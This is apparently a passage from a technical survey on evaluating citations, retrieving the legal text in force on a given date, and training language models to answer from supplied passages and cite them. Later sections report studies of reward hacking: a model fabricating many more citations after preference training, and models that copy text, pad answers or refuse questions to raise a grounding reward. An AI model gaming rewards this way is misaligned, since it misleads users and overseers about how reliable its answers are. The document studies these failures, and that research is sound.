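The second sentence needs both clause 1, which gives the 28 days, and clause 2, which gives the day of discharge. The passage on fees adds nothing. Recall is 0.5 because two of the four sentences have support, and precision is 0.6 because three of the five citations count as precise.

The scores do not distinguish the third sentence, which correctly answers the user's question, from the fourth, which is invented. Adding citations to the third would not help, because the two clauses do not contain the user's hospital dates. *AttriSwarm* (2026), a system for citing regions of document pages, addresses this by giving its language-model judge the question along with the evidence and allowing ordinary arithmetic. *CiteEval* (2025) instead sorts sentences by whether they come from the question,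 the retrieved text, earlier sentences of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. An evaluator can then require a source for an invented fee rule but not for a subtraction.

An answer can also get high citation scores without addressing the question. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it earns almost perfect citation scores, so they measure correctness separately. Their automatic scores matched human judgements on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. Agreement is lower for precision because φ cannot express partial support. If the first sentence also cited a leaflet that mentioned 28 days but no starting date, the leaflet would count as irrelevant under the formula, while a person might say that it supports half the sentence.

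Some evaluators use a scale instead. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) instructs its judge to rate a statement as fully supported if the snippet supports "most information" in it and the wording is almost identical, and as partially supported if the snippet covers more than half. *AttriSwarm* gives full marks only if every claim has support. The stricter threshold is safer for deadlines, because a sentence can match clause 1 almost word for word but start the period on a different day.

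Not every citation is meant as support. Lawyers write "but see" before citing a source that disagrees, so an entailment test would mark a proper citation as an error. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) worked with three legal analysts to separate substantive citations, which back a legal rule, from those that record a case's history or give background. About 70% of the citations in the court opinions and briefs studied were substantive. The analysts largely agreed on whether a substantive citation supports its proposition. All three gave the same verdict on nine of ten citations from opinions and eight of ten from briefs, though these are small samples.

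### Must the claim follow from the text alone?

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test from decisions of New York's highest court. It contains claims that a decision supports, claims that it refutes, and claims for which it provides no evidence, labelled "not found". One "not found" claim describes a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section covers this offence, and Demir and Canbaz accept that the description is legally accurate, but they label it "not found" because the opinion doesn't explain what the section number means.

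Under this strict reading of support, a claim must follow from the cited text alone. A more permissive reading comes from a series of contests in which programs had to decide whether one text implies another. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reproduces the contests' guidelines. In the second contest, a text entailed a statement if a human reader would typically infer that the statement "is most likely true". Readers could use common knowledge, for example that a country's president is one of its citizens. Linguists define entailment more narrowly, requiring the statement to be true in every situation in which the text is true, and some objected to using the word for anything looser.

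Under the permissive reading, whether the source supports the claim in the traffic case depends on the reader. A New York defence lawyer may know section 600 by heart, but most other readers will never have heard of it, so the source would support the claim for the lawyer and not for most others.

A better argument for strictness is that it stops the checker from relying on memory. If the limit for permit appeals rose from 21 to 28 days last year, a language model that checked citations from memory could accept "21 days" even though the cited clause now says 28. Models that know the current law can also make mistakes, because they tend to accept claims that are generally true but missing from the cited text. Both *AttriSwarm* and *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* forbid their judges to use outside knowledge, and *AttriSwarm* adds the rule "Missing context is not support."

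"Most likely true" is also too weak a standard for rules with rare exceptions. Few people are in hospital when the council refuses them a permit, so a reader of clause 1 could infer that any given applicant's time most likely runs from the notice. This is false for the applicants who need clause 2.

The strict reading conflicts with the way experts write. Magesh and colleagues note that lawyers write legal documents for other lawyers and rely on an immense amount of background knowledge. An opinion can refer to an offence by its section number because its readers can look the number up. Technical texts do the same, as when Philadelphia's building code refers to steel standards without reprinting them. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect strict annotators to reject some legitimate inferences for this reason. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply the "according to" test strictly, but their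 experiments do not settle the matter because annotators could flag a source that required expert knowledge, which excluded it from the ratings. The texts that cause the most trouble for a strict rule were therefore the most likely to be excluded. Even simple cases needed some background knowledge. A reader given the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films has to know that they make up the whole trilogy to accept that it lasts 558 minutes in total.

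Citing the missing premise answers most of this objection. The opinion does not explain section 600(2)(a), but the statute does, and the two together establish the claim. Since Gao and colleagues' formula joins all cited passages before testing them, the claim would pass even a strict check. Citing Rule 26 likewise supplies the missing premise for the date of 30 June. The extra citation lets a reader verify the background knowledge, including whether it is still current. The system must find a second text, but one exists for the traffic case. Demir and Canbaz use the same label for a claim with an uncited premise and a claim with an invented detail, such as a false filing date, although no further citation could support the invented detail.

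Arguments by analogy need a different answer. Verma observes that much legal argument applies a court's reasoning about one situation to another that the court never considered. A lawyer for the prisoner whose permit the council refused might argue that clause 2 protects people who cannot easily deal with their post, and that prisoners are in the same position. The clause does not support the claim that prisoners get extra time, but it can support the claim that a lawyer could argue they should. Taranukhin and Shwartz would accept such a claim if the answer also states the current law accurately and discloses any contrary authority.

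Nobody can cite a source for every word, so some background has to remain unstated. Taranukhin and Shwartz's test for consequential claims, if applied to premises as well, suggests that a premise needs its own source when changing it would change what the user should do. An answer to the user who spent more than two weeks in hospital doesn't need to define "in-patient". But for someone who spent one night under observation in an emergency department, the deadline may depend on what that word means, and an answer that cites only the two clauses relies on an unsourced definition.

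## Finding the text that governs the question

The meaning of "in-patient" may depend on a definition elsewhere in the permit regulation or in another statute, and a system has to find that definition. Search engines find passages that resemble the question, but resemblance is a poor guide to whether a text applies. That depends on when and where the text was in force, who issued it, and how later laws or court rulings affected it, which the wording of a passage often doesn't show.

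### Similar text that does not apply

Suppose the limit in clause 1 rose from 21 to 28 days for notices dated 1 October or later. A user whose notice is dated 3 September asks how long they have to appeal. The 21-day version governs that notice, but the collection also holds the 28-day version and a nearly identical clause from a neighbouring town.

BM25 gives the two versions the same score because they differ only in a number that the question does not contain, and we assume the program breaks the tie in favour of the newer one. Embeddings hardly separate them either. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, point out that successive versions of a French tax article often differ by a single rate or threshold, so their embeddings lie closer to each other than to anything else in the collection.

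In its general form, the reciprocal rank fusion from the earlier permit example gives a passage *d* the score

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

where *R* is the set of ranked lists and *k* is a constant that limits the advantage of a first place. With *k* at 25, the result could be:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1, 28 days | 1 | 2 | 0.0755 |
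| Neighbouring town's clause | 3 | 1 | 0.0742 |
| Clause 1, 21 days | 2 | 3 | 0.0728 |

The only text that answers the question comes last, and given these ranks it would come last for any positive *k*. Fusion combines two similarity measures, neither of which accounts for dates or places.

### Applicable text that does not look similar

The opposite problem arises when a question describes a situation without naming the legal issue. Someone might write that a neighbour's fence has stood on their land for twenty years. The governing rule is about "adverse possession", which can turn long occupation into ownership, and its text may share almost no words with the question.

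Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, built two tests of legal retrieval. One uses questions from the American bar exam, with a pool of about 857,000 passages to search. The other asks yes-or-no questions about housing law in a given state. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between a question and its correct passage averages below 0.1, compared with about 0.26 in common search benchmarks.

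The main measure is recall@10, the share of questions for which the top ten results include the correct passage. On the bar exam questions, BM25 scored 5% and a standard embedding model 7%, compared with 40% and 69% on Natural Questions, a general test. The two methods found at least one relevant statute for 41% and 51% of the housing questions, with the search already limited to the right state.

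Reasoning about the question before searching helped. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 name the legal issue and suggest rules that might address it, then added this text to the search query. Recall on the bar exam questions rose by 6 percentage points for BM25 and 9 for the embedding model. Paraphrasing the question did not help, and a larger embedding model that already searched well gained nothing from the added reasoning.

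Better search did not always produce better answers. The small model Llama 3 8B improved by only 20% even with the correct passage in its prompt, so a search that succeeds on 10% more questions could add about 2% at most. GPT-4o-mini gained 24 points on the housing questions when given the passages that search returned, but it struggled to apply even correct passages to the bar exam. Both models are old, and current ones probably make better use of the passages they receive.

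### Rules cut off from their context

Splitting a statute into passages can make the governing text harder to find and understand. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from the Brazilian constitution. A user asks whether religious organisations are exempt from taxes, and the search returns item VI(b) of Article 150, which begins "religious entities and temples of any cult". This fragment lists organisations but states no rule about them. Item VI contains the ban on levying taxes, and the article's opening clause lists the public bodies it binds. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that item VI(b) depends on the clauses above it and not the reverse.

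Cross-references cause similar trouble. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test built from Thai court decisions, describes a section of the Bankruptcy Act that protected good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections". A passage containing only that section does not state what those effects are. In 1999 an amendment changed the phrase to "Section 115", which removed the protection against section 114. The Supreme Court had decided a buyer's case under the older text in 1996, and a system that used the newer text would answer the same question differently.

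A developer can put the headings and the governing clause before each passage, or search small passages but give the model the whole section that contains the best match. Neither method brings in a definition from a different act. That requires stored links from each rule to its definitions and exceptions, and the program has to include the linked text whatever its similarity score. Following links also avoids a fixed cutoff, which could drop some of a rule's exceptions.

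### The right clause from the wrong document

In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) ran an ordinary embedding search over 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret. More than 95% of the passages it returned came from the wrong agreement. For a question about whether Evelozcity's agreement let the recipient independently develop similar information, the search returned the title of another company's agreement. The clause that answers the question doesn't mention Evelozcity, so once the agreement was split into passages, nothing connected the clause to the company.

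Their remedy takes little extra computation. A language model writes a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and a program adds it to the start of every passage from that document before computing the embeddings. In the Evelozcity case, the summary contained the company's name, and the search found the clause. Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document, to an average of 19%.

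The search still recovered only 42% of the relevant text on average, so finding the right document was only part of the task. Legal experts helped design more detailed summaries that listed items such as the parties, duration and exclusions, but these did no better overall. For Evelozcity, they led the search to the right agreement but then to its introductory boilerplate. Adding keyword search didn't help much either. Putting three quarters of the weight on keywords lowered the wrong-document rate by one percentage point but lowered recall by five.

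The method relies on the question to identify the document. People who ask about a permit rarely know the regulation's name, and a short summary of its subject would be the same for the 21-day and 28-day versions unless it gave their dates. Reuter and colleagues did not test statutes or court decisions.

### The version in force on the relevant date

Questions about past events often have to be answered from an earlier version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. In a case from 2014, a woman had died without a husband, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them the following year. When given the current text, a model produced a ruling in the sister's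 favor, but its ruling matched the court's when it was given the earlier version.

To measure how much such errors worsen answers, they gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the sections each court had relied on, once in the version in force on the day of the decision and once in today's version. Three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric of the Thai bar exam.

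| What happened to the cited law | Questions | Points lost with today's text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| The relevant rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The losses look small partly because many models were weak to begin with. The best model lost 1.35 points on repealed law. Where the rule had changed, the models cited nearly the same section numbers as before, so a checker that compared only section numbers would miss most of these errors.

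A metadata filter can prevent them. Each version is labelled with the dates it took effect and ceased to apply, and the program discards any that were not in force on the relevant date before it ranks the rest. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested such a filter on German statutes. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without consulting an available judge. The order was unlawful, but an amendment that took effect that August would have allowed it. The table gives the share of correct conclusions on 113 questions where an earlier version governs.

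| Model | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Many of these questions are yes-or-no, so guessing can earn a decent score. Web search did clearly worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because it tends to return current text.

The largest effect comes from Cymbler and colleagues, who asked eleven models 209 questions about past French tax rules. The models averaged 2.7% with a search over current law and 98.3% with a date-conditioned search over all versions. The low figure is partly due to the design, which kept only questions that every model had failed from memory. For all but one of these, the current text lacks the answer. The high figure is more informative, but 84% of the questions mention the article number, which makes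 the right article easy to find. A date filter chooses between versions of a provision, but the search still has to find the provision. On the Thai questions, which come from the facts of real cases, switching to dated law raised the rate at which search found the court's sections only from 40% to 48% and recovered about half of the lost points.

Someone also has to choose the date to filter by. Prior and colleagues extract it from the question automatically, which works when the question contains one relevant date. In the permit example, the relevant date is that of the notice, and a filter set to the day of the user's question would discard the version that applies. De Martim distinguishes the date on which a rule enters the official record, the date on which it enters into force and the date from which it applies to events. These dates can be far apart when a legislature delays a law or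 makes it retroactive. The Thai test uses the date of the court's decision, but some of its cases involve statutes repealed before that date.

The filter also needs a collection of accurate past versions. Amending acts usually state only the new wording, so a publisher has to apply them one after another to produce a full text. In a study cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), language models produced the exact text for only 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. France's official database supplies every version of a tax article with its dates. Germany has no authoritative machine-readable equivalent, so Prior and colleagues used unofficial versions from a private website.

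### Place, rank and edition

The same kind of filter works for jurisdiction. In their housing test, Zheng and colleagues searched only the statutes of the state in question, which reduced 1.8 million passages to between about 11,000 and 156,000. If a user doesn't say where they live, the system can't apply the filter and should ask. A filter can also be too narrow, since one that admits only state statutes excludes any federal statute that overrides them.

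Court decisions are harder to filter because a decision may bind some courts but not others. In the United States, a federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its own region but not those in other regions. A trial court's opinion about a hospital patient who missed a deadline might closely match the permit question but bind no other court, while the controlling decision concerns a prisoner and covers the point in one paragraph. The system therefore needs data on which court made each decision and which court would hear the user's case, so that it can put binding decisions first and label the others as merely persuasive.

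Philadelphia's building code keeps specific editions of ASTM standards in force, but ASTM has replaced most of them, so filtering standards by their own dates would fail there. The system has to find the building code that applies in the city on the relevant date, then follow its references to the exact editions. It also needs separate links for local amendments.

### Overruled decisions

When a court decision is overruled, the overruling appears in a different document, perhaps decades later. A search can therefore return a decision that matches the question perfectly, with no sign that its rule is no longer law.

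Lawyers use citators to deal with this. The two best known in the United States are KeyCite, on Westlaw, and Shepard's, on Lexis. For each decision, they list the later decisions that cite it and label how each one treated it, for instance whether it followed the earlier decision, distinguished it as concerning a different situation, or overruled it. Warning symbols summarise the result. A red flag in KeyCite means the decision is no longer good law on at least one point.

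A RAG system with access to such records can attach them to each passage as metadata. Removing every flagged decision would also discard valid holdings, since a court may overrule one holding and leave the others intact. It would still miss Lexis+ AI's error on abortion law, where the tool took the overruled *Casey* standard from *Reynolds*, a decision that had no such flag. To catch this error, a program has to look up the treatment of the decisions that *Reynolds* relies on. For a question about the past, it also needs the date of the overruling, because the overruled decision was good law until then.

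Both citators are commercial products, so a developer without a licence might have a language model read the later opinions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley tested this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), using 236 cases in which the US Supreme Court expressly overruled earlier decisions. They gave each model the full overruling opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which decisions it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them correctly in 73% of cases and GPT-5 in 71%. GPT-5 reached 82% on opinions since 1954 but 35% on the 17 from before 1882.

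The models sometimes did worse when the question named both cases. When asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 correctly said yes 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 42% of the time and answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 questions. The correct answer was always yes, so the test did not measure how often a model would wrongly say that a valid precedent had been overruled. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

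The official database of European Union law records which acts repeal, correct or extend others. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) turned seven such relations into 1,127 multiple-choice questions. They also planted misleading changes in the supplied texts, such as altered effective dates, and told the models that they could disregard context that seemed wrong. The models tended to trust the altered texts, and larger models did so more. Taking a text's legal status from an official record or a citator is therefore safer than letting the model infer it from the passages a search returns.

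### Does legal search need more than similarity?

de Martim argues that better embeddings cannot cure these failures, because a text's validity comes from official acts and not from what it resembles. On this view, a search result is adequate for legal use only if it meets conditions of structure, time and cause. The system must be able to recover the clauses that give a fragment its meaning. Each version it returns must have been valid on the relevant date, and if none was, the system must report that instead of substituting another version. It must also be able to name the acts that produced the current state of the law, as a chain

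$$\xrightarrow{\;e_0\;}s_0\xrightarrow{\;e_1\;}s_1\xrightarrow{\;e_2\;}\cdots\xrightarrow{\;e_n\;}s_n$$

in which the first event *e*₀ creates the state *s*₀, and each later event turns the previous state into the next. A state can be a text or its binding interpretation. A version graph stores these states and events as linked records.

The Brazilian constitution's presumption of innocence shows why interpretations should be included. Its wording has not changed since 1988, but the Supreme Court's reading of it has. In 1991 the Court allowed imprisonment once an appeal court had confirmed a conviction. In 2009 it required a final judgment first, in 2016 it reversed itself, and in 2019 it returned to the 2009 rule. Filtering the text by date would return the same wording for all of these years, even though the law changed.

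de Martim reports no experiment, but the work on dated statutes tests part of the argument. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter from their system, its accuracy dropped substantially, which supports the claim that similarity alone does not select the right version. Yet Cymbler and colleagues reached 98.3% without a graph, using only dated versions and a search that respected the dates. This does not contradict de Martim, whose definition of a valid state allows a program to read it from stored dates. It does suggest that a developer can meet the condition of time for many statutory questions without recording the act behind every change.

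Stored dates were enough for the French questions because they ask for a figure on a given date. A question about someone imprisoned in Brazil in 2017 could be answered from stored dates only if an editor had also recorded the court's rulings as dated events. The French and German experiments cover only changes in the text of statutes, so the argument for the fuller graph depends on examples like this one. The graph's main drawback, which de Martim acknowledges, is the cost of having experts build and maintain it.

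### Searching in several rounds

An agent can do some of this linking when the question arrives, for instance by searching for a definition of "in-patient" after reading clause 2. In the Thai test, Akarajaradwong and colleagues let 33 models write their own queries, with ten results per search and no limit on the number of searches. Out of 10 points, 27 models scored between 0.21 and 2.60 points higher than when they answered from memory. The other six scored up to 0.31 points lower, and four of those never used the search tool.

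Models that knew little Thai law gained the most. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from about 3.8 to 6.4, the same score it got when given the court's own sections. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model, already scored 7.40 from memory and reached 7.78. Among the models that searched, the average number of searches per question ranged from 1.2 to 45.5 and was unrelated to rank.

Even strong agents missed some of the sections that the court had relied on. The 13 proprietary models cited between 69% and 88% of them, and 39% to 64% of the models' own citations were to sections that the court had not used. Most of these extra citations did little harm to the grades, but they would add work for a lawyer who had to check them all.

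The experiment compares searching with not searching, so it cannot show how much the second and later rounds help. The German results suggest that the choice of collection can matter more than the number of searches. ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both did worse when they could run their own web searches than with a single date-filtered search of the statutes.

An agent that chooses its own searches can stop too early. De Martim notes that a question about past law may require the agent to fetch the version in force, check whether a binding ruling had changed its meaning, and check whether a later act had replaced it. If the agent skips a step, its answer can look just as convincing. An agent that writes its own database queries might also omit the condition that excludes repealed versions. A developer can prevent these omissions by building the required checks into the search program and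 leaving only the choice of search terms to the model. The Thai test applied its date filter to every search, so no model could leave it out.

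## Training a model to answer from supplied text and cite it

Even when a search returns every passage that governs a question, the model may overlook one or cite the wrong one. Training a model to make fewer of these errors takes thousands of examples, each with a question, some passages and a correctly cited answer. Few such collections exist, so developers usually have other language models write the examples.

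### Making the training examples

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, made 40,000 examples in modern Greek, mainly from documents on energy, law, finance and medicine. For each passage, a language model wrote roughly three questions that imitated those of real users and asked only for details in the passage. Nobody had to mark which passage answered a question, because each question was written from a known passage.

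A model must also be trained to reject passages that look right but don't answer the question. To find such passages, an embedding search collected similar passages from the same field for each question. A program skipped the top few results, which might also answer the question, and dropped near-copies of the right passage.

A second model, the teacher, then answered each question using only the right passage. The program shuffled this passage with two to five wrong ones and numbered them. If the right passage came fourth, the target was the teacher's answer followed by "[4]". In about a fifth of the examples, every passage was wrong and the target was a refusal.

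In a language model's audit of the 30,903 cited answers, 95.2% contained only what their passage supported, and 3 had the wrong citation. Wrong citations were expected to be rare, because the teacher was given only one passage and the program had its number. The 95.2% figure implies that roughly 1,500 examples teach the model to add unsupported material. But the auditing model also wrongly flagged 23.5% of refusals in a control group where refusing was certainly correct.

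Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report that every answer cites exactly one passage, that all the refusals use one of two stock phrases, and that 8.7% of the answers are extremely short. The lack of answers that cite two passages matters most for law. The hospital patient's appeal deadline in the invented permit regulation depends on two clauses, and the collection contains no example of combining two sources. Dropping near-copies could also do harm with statutes. The 21-day version of clause 1 is a near-copy of the 28-day version, so this filter would remove the passage that a legal model most needs to learn to reject.

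Supervised fine-tuning on these examples minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is token *t* of the target answer, and π with subscript θ gives the probability that the model assigns to it. The citation "[4]" counts no more than any other token, even though a wrong number there ruins the citation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a mixture of these examples and about 207,000 general ones, because training on cited answers alone would have taught it the format but weakened its other skills. They tested it on Greek Wikipedia questions with 8 to 40 passages each. When the right passage was included, correct answers rose from 29.4% to 66.9%, and answers supported by the passages rose from 25.2% to 84.5%. The model that graded correctness was from the same family as the one that wrote the questions,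 which may have affected the correctness score. The trained model refused only 30.5% of unanswerable questions.

The gap between 84.5% and 66.9% means more than one answer in six was supported by the passages but wrong. Correctness also fell from 76.5% with 8 passages to 59.3% with 40. The training examples contained at most six passages.

### GopherCite and its successors

Training on cited answers long predates such recipes. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, write tens of thousands of answers with quotations from web pages. Human raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Fine-tuning Gopher on about 5,000 good examples produced GopherCite.

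Raters then compared answers in pairs. The developers trained a smaller model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer people would prefer. They used this reward model in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers.

| Method | Factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
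| Fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of many | 75% | 67% |

The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, on 115 factual questions and 121 requests for explanations. Reinforcement learning improved first answers, but choosing from many candidate answers helped more. When GopherCite declined the roughly 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, the best figures rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

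GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, because a web page can support a false claim. Restricting a system to sources of record removes most of that problem, but the reward model's limited input would still be a weakness. To match what users see, the reward model received only the quotation and not the page around it. If GopherCite had quoted clause 1 to the hospital patient, the reward model could not have detected that clause 2 changes the deadline.

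Later methods train the model to review its own citations. Self-RAG (2024) trains a model to retrieve passages, write an answer and criticise it. *FineRef* (2026) has the model write an answer, name the type of error in each citation and correct the answer, and rewards it separately for naming the error correctly and for improving the text. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) observed that Self-RAG and some other methods improved citation quality at the expense of correctness, or the reverse. Its own method, which learns from pairs of answers, raised citation F1 (a combined score for precision and recall) by an average of 8.0 points over fine-tuning alone.

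### Learning from pairs of answers

The usual method of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which scores an answer *y* by how much more probable it has become since training began:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here, π with subscript "ref" is the model before this training, and β is a constant, often about 0.1. For a chosen answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, the loss, which *SCIRGC* (2025) applies to citation sentences, is

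$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A pair for the permit question could look like this:

> Chosen: Because you were in hospital on the date of the notice, the period runs from your discharge (clause 2).
>
> Rejected: Because you were in hospital on the date of the notice, the period runs from your discharge (clause 1).

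Both answers are true and have a citation, but clause 1 contains nothing about hospitals. At the start of training, both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if training makes the chosen answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable.

The pair works well because the answers are identical up to the clause number. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the shared words contribute equally to both scores and cancel out, and only the choice of clause affects the loss. *SelfCite* (2025) produces pairs of this kind without human labels, by sampling several sets of citations for the same statements and marking the best set as preferred. In *SCIRGC*, people wrote the chosen texts and a model wrote the rejected ones. Those pairs also differ in style, so the trained model may learn to write more like a scholar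 without citing any better.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the chosen answer. For example, if the chosen answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one a hundredth as probable, the loss falls to 0.52.

Whoever chooses between the answers should also have read the sources. Otherwise they can reward an answer for looking well supported without being able to tell whether it is. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how people and language models judge answers to scientific questions. People preferred fewer but more varied citations. The models had stronger preferences than people about some aspects of citations, even though they could not see the sources.

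*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether this kind of training encourages models to invent citations. Naboulsi asked models at different stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The later stages raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in the fully trained models, but not in the base models. Naboulsi also built a preference model using only surface features of the citations. It ranked the fully trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

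Naboulsi calls reward hacking a possible but unproven explanation. Reward hacking means scoring high on a measure without having the quality it stands for. The models may instead have been following the instruction to provide citations. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Rewards and how models exploit them

For reinforcement learning, many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and each answer *i* receives an advantage

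$$A^{(i)}=\frac{R^{(i)}-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where *R* is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

The simplest rewards check only the final result. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites, using a single pass-or-fail reward. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines a reward for the correct answer with a check on whether the evidence supports each sentence of the model's reasoning.

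*DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes research reports, scores the citations themselves. One part of its reward is the share of cited labels that match a real search result. Another is a recall score for each claim *c*:

$$r(c)=\begin{cases}1,\ 0.5\text{ or }0 & \text{if } c \text{ has citations that give full, partial or no support}\\ 1-\text{NeedCite}(c) & \text{if } c \text{ has no citations}\end{cases}$$

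NeedCite is 1 if a judging model classifies the claim as needing a source, and 0 otherwise. To measure precision, the judge classifies the cited text as relevant or irrelevant to the claim.

Under these definitions, a model can score well in several ways without citing well. The judge reads all the passages cited for a claim as one joined text. An answer to the permit question could cite clause 1, clause 2 and the passage on fees after every sentence. The joined text would support each sentence and would probably count as relevant, so the answer could earn full marks. The precision formula of Gao and colleagues scores each citation separately and would penalise the one to the passage on fees. Adding claims too obvious to need a source also raises the score. If one of two claims has support, average recall is 0.5, and adding two such claims raises it to 0.75.

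*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) computes its citation reward as 0.6 times F1 plus 0.4 times a format score, so well-formatted citations that support nothing can still earn 0.4. Under GRPO, this bonus affects training only when some answers in the group are badly formatted, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any bonus that every answer receives.

*Thomson* (2026) looks up citations, including legal case citations, in outside databases, and adds a diversity term so that the model can't pad its answer with one easily found source. When a single clause settles a legal question, this term could reward citing an unnecessary second source.

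So far these are consequences of the formulas. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, observed what models actually learned when the reward was the share of sentences that the passages support. The quickest way to raise that share was to copy. In human labels for an existing dataset, the passages failed to support 12.2% of sentences that models had written in their own words, but only 1.9% of copied ones. If *s*_a and *s*_c are the shares of own and copied sentences that have support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

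$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

With those figures, a model that went from copying nothing to copying everything would gain about 10 points without becoming any more reliable when writing in its own words.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on a test of ambiguous factual questions. All figures except length are percentages, and the last column gives the share of expected facts that appear in the answers.

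| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with limit on drift | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers lost more than a third of the expected facts. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour, stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, the model refused most questions, and 67% of its sentences were empty, meaning that they followed from the question alone. In the permit example, "You are asking about an appeal deadline" would be an empty sentence.

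Pham and colleagues' remedy is to credit individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the others in the group of answers. Across four models and five sets of questions, the share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number that were supported rose by 46%. Exact match, the score in the last column, stayed within one point of the untrained models.

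This reward never credits a refusal, which is a weakness when the model answers from official texts. The trained models refused less often even when the passages contained no answer. The reward also gives nothing for quoting a statute word for word, though a lawyer may well want the exact wording. But the hospital patient needs a sentence in the model's own words, because quoting clause 2 would not tell them that the deadline is 17 April.

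### Limiting what the model can write

A program can prevent some errors that training only makes less likely. *ATTRICITE*, like AquiLLM, accepts a citation only if the search returned the cited paper.

A program can also enforce exact quotations. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) make the model follow each claim with a document's label and a quotation from that document. The program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a label or a quotation, and during a quotation it allows only tokens that continue the document's text. If the model has quoted "the period in clause 1" and the next word in the document is "runs", the model can only write "runs".

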